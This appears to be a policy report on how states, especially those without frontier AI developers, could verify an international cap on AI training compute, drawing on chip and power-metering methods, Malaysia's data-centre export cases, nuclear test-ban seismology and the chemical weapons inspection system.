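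Researchers have also looked for checks that don't rely on the chip's own record, since the operator has unlimited physical access to the chip. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors to estimate a site's total computation, which inspectors could compare with the declared total. Harack and colleagues describe network equipment that would produce fingerprints of all traffic. The operator would later reveal the underlying data inside a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together, where programs would check it against the fingerprints and the rules. A state without frontier developers could help run such a centre, but it would still need specialists to find out whether the equipment and programs worked as claimed.

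### How soon the methods could be ready

Baker and colleagues arrange verification methods in six layers. One is security features in the chips. Two use devices outside the chips: network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a weakness in one would not defeat the whole system.

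The layers that depend on people are the closest to being ready for use. Inspectors could interview the site's technicians about the 40 days and look for contradictions, which requires preparation and good interpreters more than new technology. How well interviews work depends on how many employees know about a violation, how loyal they are, and how well they lie. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the chip features and external devices until research on these technologies makes substantial progress.

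Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about timing. They reach three main conclusions:

- States could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology. They cannot yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but a few years of serious effort could change that.
- Detailed rules for mobile devices, especially weapons, face technical and political barriers that may prevent agreement.
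- Research and policy work now would lower the later costs and security risks of verification.

By one estimate, engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware, even if rival governments trusted them.

The estimate of several months may be realistic for a simple sensor, but it looks too short for a complete inspection system. Harack and colleagues say the difficulty, cost and duration of installing their network system on a large scale remain unclear. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to develop one version of a secure processor that sits beside each chip, and another year to mass-produce and install it. The 2026 power experiments also support the longer estimate, because they measured single chips and relied on simulations for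 whole sites. Inspectors could start using chip counts, cameras and interviews much sooner.

### Who could do the work

Shavit roughly estimates that inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching any training run of 10^25 FLOP in the world within a month of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had active in 2021. The calculation assumes ten million chips, more than five times the world's stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. Shavit chose these figures to allow for several years of growth.

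The estimate depends heavily on the cap. At 10^24 FLOP, the same calculation gives roughly 2,300 inspectors. The estimate also assumes a rate of 1,000 chips per person and leaves out the engineers who would run the trusted cluster and the analysts who would assess the results.

A small state could send a few people to international teams and keep a few at home who can question the findings, so it would not need hundreds of its own inspectors. What these few people could contribute depends on the task. The last column below is an inference from the skills involved. "Train" means the state could prepare its existing engineers or technicians, "hire" means it would probably have to recruit someone with direct experience, and "borrow" means it would rely on a secretariat, an ally or a shared facility.

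| Task | Skill | Equipment | Access | Train, hire or borrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips and compare them with the register | Data-centre technician, basic statistics | Serial-number reader, copy of the register | Server halls and chips | Train |
| Monitor gates and cameras | Security technician | Cameras, seals | Entrances and server halls, continuously | Train |
| Look for tampering inside chips | Hardware security specialist | Specialised laboratory, genuine chips for comparison | Removal of sampled chips | Hire specialists, borrow the laboratory |
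| Measure power | Electrical engineer, signal analyst | Current probes or a site meter | Power cables, plus code review for reference recordings | Train for measurement, hire for analysis and code review |
| Check limits on connections between chips | Network engineer | Cable plans, network test equipment | Cables and switches, no code | Train |
| Analyse copied network traffic | Network security and AI specialists | Approved taps, which still need development | Data passing between chips | Borrow |
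| Interview staff | Interviewer, interpreter, technical adviser | None beyond recording equipment | Private conversations with employees | Train interviewers, hire the adviser |
| Examine logs and utilisation figures | Engineer who has managed large training runs | Ordinary computers | Activity logs and declarations | Hire |
| Re-run part of a training run | AI engineers, computer security specialists | Trusted cluster | Code, data and checkpoints inside the cluster | Borrow the cluster, hire someone to question the result |

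## Which states have the chips, the specialists and the intelligence today?

States joining an AI treaty would fall into three groups. The frontier states, chiefly the United States and China, have the leading developers and most of the chips. Other host states, such as Malaysia and Singapore, have large data centres but no frontier developer, and foreign companies own or rent much of the equipment. Most states, including the delegate's, have neither developers nor large data centres. A state's group depends largely on its share of the chips, but its ability to verify depends more on its staff and intelligence sources.

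### Chips

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of the computing power in AI chips has gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including the chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18% to everyone else. If the same shares apply to the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, some 190 other countries have about 3.6 million between them.

AI chips are unevenly spread across countries. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, maps the facilities where the largest cloud companies rent out AI chips. "Compute North" countries have chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries have chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries have no such facilities. The New York Times, reporting in 2025 on later work by the same researchers, counted 32 countries with AI data centres. The research covers public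 clouds, so it leaves out private and military sites. Wealth does not guarantee a large share of the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leading supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles in AI.

A state does not necessarily control the chips on its territory. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, therefore also ask which country's companies own the data centres and which country's supply the chips. Japan's Noetra project, for example, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips on which Japanese companies will train models for robots. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the cluster will still be exposed to US jurisdiction because the chips are American.

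China's share of the world's AI compute also depends on whether one counts the chips its companies own or the chips they use. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they also rent chips abroad. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that about 24% of China's compute comes from foreign data centres. It attributes three quarters of that foreign compute to Southeast Asia. The institute says this compute is hard to measure because cloud companies rarely reveal their customers. If the estimate is right, inspectors who visited only China would miss nearly a quarter of the compute that Chinese companies use.

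Some of that rented compute is used for training. The analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, citing a White House statement, said in an interview for Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. A treaty that capped training might have required Thailand to declare that run, although neither the developer nor the chips' designer was Thai.

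A state with money can buy chips within months if the US government allows the sale. It would not need many to verify a treaty, because it could replay part of a training run on a small trusted cluster, which several treaty members could share. Lack of experience is a more serious disadvantage, since few engineers in a state without chips will have run them in large numbers.

### Specialists

With no treaty to verify, governments have had little reason to hire verification staff. The closest most of them have is an AI safety institute, a public body that studies the risks of advanced models. Its staff usually test how models behave, which is a different job from inspecting a data centre. Still, someone who has trained models could read an activity log or question a utilisation figure, and a security specialist could look for ways to bypass a monitoring device.

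The institutes started with very different resources. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute in 2023, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Canada announced C$50 million over five years. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 with plans for about 30 people, and Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre that had started with S$50 million. Kenya was the only African founding member of the international network of institutes, and joined before it had an institute of its own. Some of these figures have probably changed a good deal since.

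Australia announced its institute in December 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, according to Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*. Assuming a specialist costs A$250,000 a year including overheads, which may be low because AI companies also want these people, the budget would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for computers or travel. Thirty would be plenty for a national verification unit, but the institute's staff already have other work.

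They also have no mandate to verify anything. The Australian institute is an advisory body without AI-specific regulation to support it. A separate office in Canberra handles the country's nuclear and chemical treaty duties, and the Lowy Institute notes that the two bodies have no connection. Lowy wants them to design a joint research programme, and argues that a country without frontier developers has fewer conflicts of interest as a verifier.

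Institutes elsewhere have limited powers too. Britain and the United States set theirs up to test models by agreement with the companies. The European Union's AI Office has more authority. EU law lets it demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe and evaluate those models, but it has no right to inspect a data centre in Malaysia or Texas. A treaty would have to create that right, and national law would have to assign someone to carry out the inspections.

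Specialists are less concentrated than chips. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, according to Stanford HAI (2026), so a small country may have good people in its universities. Experience of very large training runs is much rarer. Stanford HAI reports that companies produce over 90% of notable models, and most of those companies are in the United States or China. Brookings quotes South Korean government figures for 2025 of 59 notable models from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. A ministry looking for someone who has managed a frontier training run would probably have to recruit a former employee of an American or Chinese company, and the state under inspection might reasonably object to that person.

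Money shortens this process only a little. A ministry can hire a consultant within weeks, but a consultant who also works for cloud companies may have a conflict of interest. Training an electrical engineer to measure power might take months. Building a small team that can challenge a secretariat's analysis would probably take several years.

### Satellites and intelligence services

Images are the easiest of these resources to buy, and some smaller states also have their own satellites. Peru ordered one from Airbus for a little over $200 million and launched it in 2016, less than two and a half years later. Its sharpest images show details of about 70 centimetres, which is slightly too coarse for identifying cooling equipment. Thailand's THEOS-2, also built by Airbus and in orbit since 2023, reaches 50 centimetres. However, a single satellite passes over a given site only every few days,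 and clouds may hide the site when it does. The United States and China, by contrast, have large fleets.

Buyers of commercial images also depend on the governments that license the sellers. In March 2025 the US government temporarily cut off the American commercial images that Ukraine had been receiving through a US government programme. A state could reduce this risk by signing contracts with sellers in several countries or keeping an archive of images of the sites it cares about.

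Intelligence services are much harder to acquire, even for a government that can buy interception equipment. Some states get part of what they need through alliances. Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand share signals intelligence with the United States under the Five Eyes arrangement. Secrecy makes the gap in intelligence between states impossible to measure, but it is probably wider than the gap in specialists. A new treaty member could not expect to close it within the first few years of an agreement.

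### What a host state would have to declare

The accused government in the delegate's case says the chips were serving customers. If it is a host state, it may only be repeating what a foreign operator told it.

A treaty would probably require each member to declare the large data centres on its territory, the chips in them and the work those chips did. Under nuclear safeguards, states already have a similar duty to keep accounts of their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check these against what they find. But in an AI data centre, one foreign company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent the chips over the internet from another continent.

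Malaysia shows how difficult such a declaration could be. Its trade minister said in November that the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes them as approved projects, which helps to explain the high total. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* puts the country's capacity at 1,400 MW and cites industry estimates that about half of it serves the Chinese market. If all 1,400 MW ran AI chips, it could power 28 data centres like the one in the delegate's case, but the true number is lower because much of the capacity runs ordinary cloud services.

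Malaysia's government has better records of chips leaving the country than of chips arriving. Companies do not need a Malaysian licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 they have needed a permit to export American ones or ship them through Malaysia (MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). MITI, the trade ministry, based this rule on a law that requires companies to give at least 30 days' notice. The permit system records only the exports that companies report, so it cannot show that no others took place. Malaysia's second finance minister said in November that the country had not approved the shipments in question, which left open whether they had happened (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

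Malaysia's government knows even less about who uses the chips. Its regulations do not require data centres to name their end users, and the trade ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that confidentiality agreements bind most operators and that some may not know who the end users are. A colocation company provides the building, power and cooling, while its tenants bring their own servers and may rent them to others. Even an honest operator could therefore be unable to tell the government whether anyone had trained a model in its building.

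### How Malaysia has learned of problems

Malaysia's government has twice had to investigate after reports from abroad. In March 2025, the United States was asking it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and the trade minister had formed a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). In June, the government was checking a newspaper report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data to train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the results home (Fortune, 2025). No server crossed a border in this account, so a permit rule for chip exports would not have caught this activity.

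The second, larger case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, describes the company's ownership as opaque. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some of the chips went to China. On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister said Megaspeed's local subsidiary was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had formally requested an investigation. Three days later, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any of its chips had left the country. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related firms on a trade blacklist, and Malaysia told data centre operators to stop serving them.

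Malaysian officials visit data centres, customs can search its files, and the government can act against companies that break the law. But the visits are routine monitoring, and the ministry warned that they did not clear a company of wrongdoing. Singapore has about 1.6 gigawatts of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Its authorities say they received limited information or assistance from their American counterparts when they investigated Megaspeed in 2025. A host state may therefore have legal authority over a site while another government holds the evidence the host needs.

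Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. The rule will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, and the government expects to present a wider data centre law to parliament in 2027. Treaty inspectors would have to know about every AI chip above the treaty's threshold, including any Chinese chips outside the US rules, and they would want to know what the chips computed. The import figures would still give them a starting point for the register.

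### Leaving the declaration to others

The US government has started to collect the missing information itself. Since 19 November, suppliers of advanced chips have needed a US licence if a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of compute to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold in a US unit of chip performance, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 39 days to perform 10^24 operations, so the rule covers clusters small enough to matter even under the strictest cap proposed so far.

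The rule also pressures data centre operators to provide information about their customers. If an operator refuses, US officials will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for qualifying American companies, subject to reporting. The US government could soon know more than the Malaysian government about who uses Malaysian data centres.

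A treaty could build on this by making the operator's home government responsible for the declaration. The United States would declare what American cloud companies ran in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres, and China would do the same for Alibaba, which iG says has six data centres in Malaysia. This would spare the host state most of the paperwork, and the home government has more power over the company's headquarters. But a frontier state that wanted to break the cap could use its own companies' sites abroad and then declare them compliant. The host government could check that declaration against its electricity and customs records, if those records were good. Inspectors would still need the host government's permission and legal authority to enter the building.

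### The cost of being inspected

A small staff could do this work. If Malaysia assigned three people to each of its 117 sites for two weeks a year, to check the operator's declaration, visit the halls and accompany foreign inspectors, it would need 702 working weeks, or about 16 full-time staff working 44 weeks a year. This estimate is rough, since a few very large sites could take up much of the team's time. Most of the staff could be electricians, customs officers and data centre technicians, but the team would also need a few AI and security specialists and a lawyer to settle what inspectors were allowed to see. Tan recommends a confidential reporting system that would let the authorities identify the affected data centres without exposing commercial secrets, and a treaty declaration would need something similar.

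Political will may be harder to find than 16 people. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and a government might prefer not to question the companies that bring it. Customers who value secrecy could move to a neighbouring country with fewer rules. But bankers told The Straits Times in November that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stopped while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. Good records could have helped operators without Chinese customers show lenders that the new rule did not affect them, though they would not have removed the uncertainty.

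Records would matter even more if the data centre in the delegate's case stood in Malaysia. The government could identify the tenant, give inspectors the electricity data for the 40 days and order the operator to preserve its logs. Without records or the power to demand them, it could offer the board little more than the tenant's denial, and it might face sanctions for a training run it had neither ordered nor known about.

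## How did states without nuclear weapons come to check a nuclear test ban?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating how many times a year foreign inspectors could look for secret nuclear tests on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three inspections and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. By 1996, when governments agreed to ban all nuclear explosions, Norway, Sweden and several other states without nuclear weapons could analyse the evidence of a secret test themselves.

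### Three inspections or seven

Other states can detect an atmospheric nuclear test from its radioactive debris, but a deep underground explosion can trap the debris. They then have to rely on seismometers, which record ground vibrations from earthquakes as well as explosions. Richards and Zavales (1996) report in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that when Eastern and Western experts met in Geneva in 1958, they had data from only one underground nuclear test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). The experts accepted only one method of distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should first move it downwards at some stations. If the signal is weak, background noise hides that first movement.

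The American estimates soon became more pessimistic. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Romney had assumed far too many earthquakes and underestimated what a good network could identify. Another American, Albert Latter, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of 300. Soviet scientists accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could do this in practice.

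By August 1962, better data had reduced the American estimate to between 10 and 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above the size that mattered most in the talks. Suppose there were 12, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would give a 25% chance of reaching the test, and seven would give 58%. If two of the 12 were secret tests, three visits would give a 45% chance of reaching at least one, and seven would give 85%. A seismologist could supply these figures, but could not say what risk of discovery would deter the Soviet government, or how much opportunity for spying that government should accept in return. An article in War on the Rocks likewise describes the two offers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to live with.

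The proposed number of inspections had changed for political reasons before. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow first offered three inspections in 1960, when Washington wanted 20, and withdrew the offer a year later. In 1963 Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, looked for a way around the remaining difference. His *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology* noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He proposed 15 inspections over five years for the whole country, with at most four in any year, and another 10 for the Kurils alone, with at most three in any year. Khrushchev could have said that he had kept to an average of three a year for the whole country, and the Americans could still have made seven visits in one year.

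Even if the two sides had agreed on the number of on-site inspections, the comprehensive ban might still have failed, because Kennedy probably lacked the votes in the Senate. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the US government had wanted in 1963. This was partly because the partial treaty let underground testing continue. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 such tests over three decades, and each one gave seismologists another known explosion to study.

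### How Sweden and Norway built their expertise

The dispute turned seismology into a well-funded science. Before 1960 the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on it. An expert panel recommended about $18 million a year, and Congress provided the money. Some of it paid for about 125 standard seismic stations, most of them abroad, which gave scientists in many countries good data for the first time. Seven stations are known to have recorded the first Soviet underground test, in October 1961, and one of them was Swedish.

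Sweden's defence research agency has made seismic measurements in the Värmland region since the 1960s, according to Olsson, who works there. In January 1966 the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal chaired a meeting in Stockholm at which the Nordic countries set up a committee of seismologists and other technical experts. They first considered building a joint seismic station. But by the summer of 1967 Sweden was planning its own at Hagfors in Värmland, and the United States had offered to pay for a much larger one in Norway. The Nordic scientists settled for exchanging data and holding regular seminars.

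*NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, gives the Norwegian side. All three spent much of their careers at NORSAR, the research institute that runs the station, so their account is well informed but not neutral. Norway's geology is good for recording Soviet tests, so the Americans wanted to build there, and the two governments signed an agreement in June 1968. The station was an array, a group of seismometers whose recordings a computer adds together with small time delays. Signals from the chosen direction reinforce each other, while much of the random noise cancels out. On completion in 1970, the array had 132 short-period seismometers in 22 groups and was 110 kilometres across.

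Norway could hardly have afforded this alone. Its defence research establishment received 41 million kroner from the US military, or about 400 million in today's money, mostly for roads, trenches and cables. The Americans also supplied the seismometers and computers, and about 100 IBM employees worked on the software. But the agreement allowed open sharing of the data, and Norwegian scientists ran the research. They invited colleagues from the United States and the Soviet Union to work with them.

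American funding was never secure. In 1976 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, changed its priorities and proposed keeping only three complete groups of seismometers. The Norwegians negotiated to keep seven. American support shrank again in the 1990s, and Norway's foreign ministry raised its payments from 2.1 million kroner in 1995 to 8.2 million in 1998. Even after Norway ratified the test-ban treaty in 1999, the ministry's funding lost about half its real value over 15 years and began to recover only in 2017. Cohen and Levinthal would have considered this a dangerous way to treat accumulated knowledge. NORSAR survived the decline in funding partly by winning research contracts from other American agencies.

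The cut of 1976 had one good result. It freed some of the seismometers for experiments, and NORSAR used them to test whether a very small array could locate an event without help from stations elsewhere. The method has four steps:

1. The computer identifies two kinds of wave from the same event, one faster than the other.
2. It reads the arrival time of each.
3. It works out the direction they came from by comparing the recordings across the array.
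4. It calculates the distance from the gap between the arrivals, since the slower wave falls further behind the further it travels.

Direction and distance together give a location. In the first experiment, six seismometers within two kilometres of each other produced locations that typically differed by 30 kilometres from those of the whole Nordic network. The network's locations had errors of 10 to 30 kilometres or more. Other countries later copied the compact design.

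Sweden made its largest contribution through the Group of Scientific Experts, which the disarmament conference in Geneva set up at Sweden's suggestion in July 1976 to work out how countries could detect tests together. Two Swedes, Ulf Ericsson and later Ola Dahlman, chaired the group, and Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was its secretary for all 20 years. Its first report, in 1978, proposed more than 50 stations that would send data to international centres. The group then tried out the exchange of data in three worldwide exercises, the last of which began in 1995. When diplomats started negotiating a comprehensive ban in 1994, they had a largely tested design for the seismic part of the system, but much less shared experience with the other technologies they wanted to include.

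### From the stations to a national judgement

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but is still not in force. CTBTO (2026), a factsheet from the treaty's organisation in Vienna, lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The treaty can take effect only once all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine have not, including the United States, Russia and China. The treaty's monitoring system has been operating in the meantime.

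When complete, the monitoring network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, 293 stations had passed the organisation's tests, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Seismic stations detect shocks in the ground. Other stations detect sound waves in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and a fourth type samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. The 50 primary seismic stations transmit data continuously, and the 120 auxiliary ones supply data when analysts need more detail about an event.

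The International Data Centre in Vienna combines the signals and works out when and where each event happened. It sends the raw data and its analysis to every signatory that wants them, and reports the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected nuclear explosion within hours. The organisation has nearly 300 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. An equal share for each signatory would be about $690,000, far less than a state would pay for its own worldwide network.

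Analysts in Vienna can mark events that look natural and leave the others on a list, but member states decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Ringdal and colleagues report that negotiators insisted on this from early on. A government normally gets technical advice from its national data centre, an institution it designates to receive and interpret the data. In Norway this is NORSAR, which has staff on duty around the clock. In Jamaica it is the Earthquake Unit of the University of the West Indies, an example of how a small state can use specialists it already employs for another purpose.

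The organisation helps members that have no such specialists. Its *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*, launched in 2022, provides secure accounts, training and computer systems to the poorest countries, landlocked developing countries and small islands. In 2024, participants from 12 countries, including Bolivia, Ethiopia and Yemen, attended a course in Vienna on accessing and analysing the recordings. Participants from 12 countries also attended an advanced course on radioactive particles that year, and two of those countries had sent people to the first course. Two more national data centres opened in 2025.

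Nearly 30 years after the treaty opened for signature, however, the initiative's goal is still for every signatory to be able to obtain and analyse the data. Training someone who can challenge an analysis from Vienna also takes much longer than installing a computer. Ringdal and colleagues expect developing countries to find the necessary expertise particularly difficult to acquire.

A national centre can help when a powerful state gives a misleading account. In August 2000 the Russian submarine Kursk sank in the Barents Sea, and the first official statement dated the accident to 13 August. Norwegian stations had recorded two explosions on 12 August, 2 minutes and 15 seconds apart. Only an array in northern Norway, about 500 kilometres away, had picked up the weaker one. NORSAR, Norway's national centre, gave the government its analysis within three days and published the evidence that week.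 Russia's official report, two years later, was consistent with that evidence.

### What members could learn from one North Korean test

North Korea announced its third nuclear test on 12 February 2013. The network recorded an event of magnitude 4.9, and any signatory could obtain its time and location from Vienna. A seismologist could also compare the recordings with those of North Korea's two earlier tests and conclude that the event was an explosion, not an earthquake.

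The seismic recordings could not prove that the explosion was nuclear, because thousands of tons of conventional explosive would shake the ground similarly. Proof depends on detecting radioactive material that escapes from the test site. A station at Takasaki in Japan detected radioactive xenon 55 days later, in proportions consistent with a nuclear explosion in February. By then, too much of it had decayed to show whether the bomb had used uranium or plutonium. Until the xenon was detected, members had to rely on North Korea's announcement and on how unlikely it was that anyone had buried so much TNT.

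The size of the explosion depended on an assumption about rock. Richards and Zavales give two formulas that relate magnitude m to explosive power Y in kilotons, one for the American test site in Nevada and one for the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

For a magnitude of 4.9, the first formula gives about 16 kilotons and the second about 4. The harder rock at the Soviet site carries the shock better, so a smaller bomb produces the same magnitude. An analyst has to decide which site North Korea's mountains resemble more, or find a better formula. A ministry without a seismologist probably couldn't make that judgment. NORSAR gives the Norwegian government detailed assessments of such tests, including information that the secretariat in Vienna has no mandate to provide.

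This uncertainty did not matter, though, because the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. A 4-kiloton explosion would violate it as much as a 16-kiloton one. The delegate in the AI case is similarly uncertain about the utilisation figure, but there the uncertainty matters, because whether a compute cap was violated depends on the total compute used.

### The quarrel over national technical means

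Once the treaty is in force, a member that suspects a test will be able to request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres. During the negotiations, governments argued over what evidence could support such a request. The United States wanted members to be free to use their national technical means, such as satellites and sensors. China, Pakistan and others objected that only a few states had advanced systems of this kind, and that those states could use them selectively or as a cover for spying.

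The treaty largely follows the American position. A request for an inspection may rest on data from the treaty's network, on technical information from national means, or on both. States must have obtained the information in line with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. In return, the sceptics got a higher voting threshold for inspections. At least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must vote in favour, a compromise between the simple majority that the United States preferred and the two thirds that China wanted.

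The negotiators also considered giving the treaty its own satellites to reduce the great powers' advantage, but decided against it because of the cost. A state with good intelligence therefore has more evidence to choose from, but it still has to persuade 29 other states. Ringdal and colleagues think it might be reluctant to reveal what its sensors can do, and expect openly available data to play the largest part in practice. Smaller members could check this data if they had the experts. No council has yet voted on a request, so nobody knows how well the compromise would work.

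### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Lowy Institute presents the test ban as a model for states without frontier AI developers. When one state blocked the treaty text in Geneva in 1996, Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. Lowy wants the Australian government to support voluntary trials of verification equipment in some of the country's 160 data centres.

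That research would be useful, but it could not make AI training detectable from abroad in the way nuclear tests are. India opposed the test ban treaty and refused to host any of the planned monitoring stations, but stations in other countries recorded the shock when it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A government that refused to let inspectors install power meters in its data centres could train a model without producing any comparable signal abroad. Adding monitoring stations in neighbouring countries would not help, though satellites might show the building and an informant might talk.

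Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle to verifying AI agreements. A recording of ground vibrations contains few commercial secrets, so the test ban organization in Vienna can send it to every member state. The War on the Rocks article warns that even limited reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, and that better AI systems might later extract more from the stored data. The United States and China might agree to reveal some of this to each other but refuse to send the same records to more than 180 governments.

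In one respect, AI researchers could progress faster than the seismologists, who had to wait for governments to explode bombs. A cooperative company could run training and inference in a data centre every day while researchers measured the difference between them. Experiments so far have mostly used single chips, so much remains to be measured. The Group of Scientific Experts began work 18 years before treaty negotiations. A similar group for AI, with members from states that have no frontier developers, could begin comparing instruments and methods now, although it would have to work much faster because the chips and training methods keep changing.

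An AI treaty could divide the work of checking sites that governments have declared between a shared centre and the members, as the test ban does with its centre in Vienna. In the delegate's case, the shared centre could send every member the site's power record and the calculations behind the estimate. An engineer at a university in her country could then repeat the analysis with different assumptions. He would still have to take the inspectors' word that the meter was on the right cable and that there was no second building.

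## How far do members of the Chemical Weapons Convention depend on its secretariat and a few laboratories?

The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1997, rely on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to collect samples, and on laboratories in about two dozen countries to identify what is in them. They rely on these specialists because evidence of a chemical attack is usually a little soil, clothing or blood, far too little to share among many governments. The test ban's centre in Vienna, by contrast, can send the same recordings to every signatory.

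### From a sample to a vote

After a suspected attack, a sample normally passes through six steps. The convention's Verification Annex sets out most of them.

1. Inspectors take the sample themselves or watch someone else take it. The state they are visiting may keep a portion.
2. They seal and number the container and record everyone who handles it from then on. This record is the chain of custody. If it has a gap, someone could have swapped or contaminated the sample.
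3. The OPCW's own laboratory, near The Hague, divides the sample. The organisation's director-general chooses at least two designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that the OPCW has approved for this work, and each receives a portion.
4. Each laboratory separates the chemicals and identifies them, mainly with a mass spectrometer. This instrument breaks molecules into fragments, whose masses form a pattern that chemists can compare with a reference.
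5. The secretariat compares the laboratories' results and reports them to the members, together with the methods used.
6. Member states decide what to do, either in the Executive Council, which has 41 members, or in the Conference, where all of them can vote. If they cannot agree by consensus, a decision of substance needs two thirds of the whole Council or two thirds of the votes cast in the Conference.

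A member without a laboratory takes part only in the last step. Before that, it relies on the secretariat to collect the samples, choose the laboratories and write the report.

### How a laboratory qualifies

OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the conditions a laboratory must meet to analyse soil, water and similar material. An outside body must accredit the laboratory's methods for chemical warfare agents. The laboratory must also have taken at least three of the last five official tests, and its three most recent grades must be three As, or two As and a B.

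The OPCW holds two of these tests a year. Each participant receives two sets of samples, for example one of soil and one of an organic liquid, according to a presentation by Atas. Each set includes a blank (the same material with nothing added) and a control containing other chemicals. The laboratory has 15 days from opening the samples to report its findings, according to WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025).

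A laboratory gets an A if it finds every hidden chemical, a B if it misses one, a C if it misses more but still finds over half, and a D if it finds fewer than half. It gets an F if it reports a chemical that is not there, however many of the hidden chemicals it finds.

A laboratory must name the right chemical and supply data that prove it. In the test that ended in March 2026, a Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because OPCW (2026) judged its data insufficient for all seven. Twelve of the 25 regular participants got an A.

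With seven chemicals in each test, the three grades together allow a laboratory to miss one chemical in 21. If a laboratory succeeds with each chemical 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 72% chance of meeting that standard. At 90%, the chance falls to 36%. Even a good laboratory can therefore fail sometimes, and a country with only one would lose its place in the network until the laboratory recovered.

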